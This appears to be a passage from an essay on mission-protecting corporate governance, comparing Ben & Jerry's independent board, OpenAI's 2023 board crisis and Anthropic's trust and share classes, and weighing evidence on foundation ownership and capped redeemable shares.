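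This arrangement worked for two decades without open conflict. The board says its objections stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont in 2008.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The independent directors objected to sales in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Against their wishes, the chief executive added that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. At least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee, Avi Zinger, sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by permanently transferring the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic names.

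The directors had a contract and the right to sue, but sued only after the transfer had closed. The merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. A federal judge nevertheless refused to grant one in August 2022. The two sides settled that December, so no court decided whether Unilever had broken its promise. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with its consent. It later promised $2 million a year, for at least ten years, for Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. In 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked the donations and several public statements.

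Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. The articles of incorporation had protected the independent directors from removal by the owner, but Magnum changed the rules on who could serve. The former directors are challenging this in court. To prevent such a move, a company should put directors' qualifications in its charter, where the golden share's veto can protect them.

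### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had much more legal power than the directors of Ben & Jerry's. It controlled the whole business, and OpenAI had warned investors in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes beforehand. It and other investors pressed for his return. When OpenAI's strategy chief told the board that its duty could not be to let the company die, one director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The board appointed a new interim chief executive on 19 November, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. The next day, about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to follow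 him unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal. Altman returned within four days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

A chapter on mission drift in *Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Law Review survey, attributes Altman's return as OpenAI's CEO to Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and to employees whom OpenAI could not replace. Nobody amended a charter or broke a rule to bring him back, so a court had nothing to enforce. A veto over asset sales would not have applied either, because Microsoft could have hired nearly all of OpenAI's staff without buying the company.

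The case is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. Fried and Reiter think safety concerns were at least part of the board's motive, but Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust instead. The board also gave staff little explanation, so the episode does not show how employees would have responded to a clear warning about a dangerous model.

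OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave public officials a larger role. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The attorney general can enforce these terms, so they are better protected than a private promise, but could also agree to relax them. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says that if OpenAI's structure made an IPO difficult, he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes.

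The safety committee also has to choose to use its power. Under OpenAI's own safety framework, the chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well the company is governed because it has to publish so little. OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap between its boards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board without a vote.

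### Anthropic's trust and its new share classes

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic) explains that the company created a special class of stock, Class T, for the trust at the close of a funding round in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley and colleagues, 2023) describes how this stock let the trustees elect a growing number of directors, which depended on the time passed and the money Anthropic had raised and would eventually reach a majority of the board.

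The company also included what it calls a failsafe, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust gained power. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its entries, cites the charter in force before the IPO as allowing two ways to change the trust from November 2025. One required 85 percent of the total voting power, and the other depended on 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock. These figures are secondhand and may not describe the company's present charter.

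A purpose trust like this one has no individual beneficiaries who can sue. The trust agreement gives enforcement rights to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The public, whose long-term benefit is the trust's purpose, has no such rights.

Anthropic's filing of October 2026 set out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
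|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

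The founders' share also elects the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. The founders' share ends once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

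Before the filing, Fried and Reiter called the failsafe a "kill switch" for investors. Investors have largely lost that power under the new structure, since Class A holders alone can never reach even a simple majority of the general vote. AI commentator Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits a plan described earlier in Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), under which employee shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

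The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, so they may care less about the share price than most founders do. But they run the company that the trust is supposed to check, and many employees have much of their wealth in its stock. If the trust's directors tried to dismiss a popular chief executive, those employees might use their votes to force a reversal, as OpenAI's staff did by threatening to resign.

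The trust still has some protection against an ordinary amendment. For example, leaving PBC status would normally need the board's approval first, and the trust chooses most of the board. Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 also made the PBC duty easier to enforce. To sue over that duty, stockholders of a private PBC must hold 2 percent of its shares, which would have been worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May valuation, while stockholders of a listed PBC need only $2 million worth.

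Much depends on who the trustees are. In October, four of the five seats were filled by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer who runs an AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is a gamble on their character. He also found no explicit rule in the prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

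### Too little power, or too much

What happened at OpenAI is consistent with Weiss's argument that whoever supplies money, computing power or expertise has influence without votes. The argument also applies to outside guardians, whom he calls "Alignment Stewards". Even a guardian who wants only what is best for society may give in to these suppliers if the company would otherwise fail.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the company needs years of high revenue to meet them. Amazon and Google have no votes through their Class N shares, but both also supply computing power, and trustees would have to consider that before slowing down a profitable model.

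Weiss's other objection is that companies sometimes behave unsafely because they miss a danger, and an outsider who doesn't care about money may be worse at spotting it than a founder who knows the product. This is true of some technical risks, but founders also have more reason to explain away a danger they have seen. Trustees can hire experts more easily than founders can set aside their own interest in the company. Weiss warned in an earlier summary on the blog of ECGI, a corporate governance institute, that two companies are too small a sample for general conclusions. His case therefore rests mainly on theory.

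Fried and Reiter fear that guardians will do too much. Investors can vote out directors who ignore them, but guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody. A company also cannot easily reward guardians for good work, because "benefiting humanity" has no agreed measure. Guardians may therefore harm both investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories but ended up making them permanent. OpenAI's board removed a chief executive it did not trust, but he returned with a friendlier board, and several safety-minded researchers later left.

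The evidence is thinner than this summary suggests. Fried and Reiter say that Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value after the announcement, but it also published disappointing results at about that time. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but Unilever also made an unpopular bid for part of the drug maker GSK in that period. The Ben & Jerry's directors obtained millions of dollars for causes they supported, so they did not fail completely on their own terms. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

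Both boards also had enough power to start a dispute but not enough to win it. The Ben & Jerry's directors could end a licence, but Unilever ran the company and could offer the licensee something better. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not make the staff stay. The two cases suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors needed a veto over transfers of the brand, and that OpenAI's board needed the staff's support before it acted. Fried and Reiter argue that a kill switch can reduce the risk to investors, but that it would also make guardians much less able to protect society.

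Fried and Reiter's point about competition is harder to answer. If only one or two AI companies have guardians, the others will do any profitable work those guardians refuse. By refusing, the guardians may still delay a dangerous product or warn the public about it, but they cannot make the industry safe by themselves.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote it as a guest report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, and the institute published it on 19 November 2026. The report finds that all three companies resolve tensions in favour of financial interest, although Google DeepMind is part of an ordinary corporation and the other two have special structures. This counts against the claim that structure alone is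 enough to keep a company to its commitments. Structure may still have some effect, since the three companies compete for the same customers and staff and may behave alike for that reason.

In the announcement *Coming Soon*, Lévesque (2026) expects public listings to weaken the mission further, but also to give outsiders new ways to hold companies to their word. Securities law penalises materially misleading statements to investors, so a listed company that promises to put safety first and secretly does otherwise could face a lawsuit. Any damages would go to investors who lost money, not to people the product harmed.

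### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

Defenders of guardians reply that such structures have worked for generations in Europe. Ries reports that 60 percent of companies with a foundation reach their fiftieth year, compared with 10 percent of those without. But these are raw survival rates, which do not correct for founders handing over companies that are already old and sound.

As a rough calculation, suppose 10 percent of ordinary companies survive to age 50, and a constant share of the surviving companies fails each year. A company that has reached 30 then has about a 40 percent chance of reaching 50. If foundations typically took over at 30, as at Grundfos, age alone would explain 30 of the 50 percentage points between the two groups. If they took over at 39, it would explain the whole difference.

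A fairer study would count only the years after a foundation took over and compare each company with others of the same age, size and profitability. Some doubt would remain, because founders know things about their companies that do not appear in the accounts. Foundation ownership may well help companies survive, since a foundation is unlikely to sell the business or borrow heavily against it, but the 60 percent figure does not measure how much it helps.

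Fried and Reiter give another reason to be careful. Bosch has a guardian but no ordinary outside investors. Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey have both, but their controlling entities have missions closely aligned with investors' interests. These companies have rarely had to choose between their mission and a large profit, whereas an AI developer might have to with every new model. A company can also survive while abandoning its mission, as Etsy did, so a company's longevity is only indirect evidence that its stewardship commitment has held.

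### What applies to redeemable shares

None of the three cases involved shares that a company could buy back at a capped price to protect its mission. Weiss's argument about leverage still fully applies to such shares, because an investor whose money the company urgently needs can demand the end of a return cap, as OpenAI's investors did. Staff pressure also applies wherever employees hold uncapped stock, though it would be weaker at a company like Sharetribe, whose staff cannot make a fortune from a sale.

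Weiss's concern about competence applies mainly to boards and trusts. The holder of a golden share only has to recognise a sale or a forbidden amendment, which requires a good lawyer but no knowledge of AI. Fried and Reiter's warning also applies much less, because the holder cannot dismiss a chief executive or announce a boycott. But a veto can still do harm. If an AI company were about to run out of money and its only rescuer wanted to buy it, a golden shareholder who vetoed the sale could leave investors with nothing and end the company's pursuit of its mission.

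Return caps also reduce the conflict between guardians and investors. The hypothetical company owes its holders $50 million, earns $20 million a year from year 6 and pays them 30 percent of its earnings. If its guardians turn down work that would have brought in a quarter of those earnings, the payments fall from $6 million to $4.5 million a year, and the company finishes paying in year 17 instead of year 14. The investors wait longer but still receive the full $50 million. With ordinary shares, the same decision would lower the value of their stake for as long as they held it.

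Once the company has redeemed every investor's shares, its guardians can no longer harm investors or be pressed by them to change course. An AI developer would still depend on its staff and on whoever supplies its computing power. If it needed another large funding round before finishing the redemptions, it would also have new investors.
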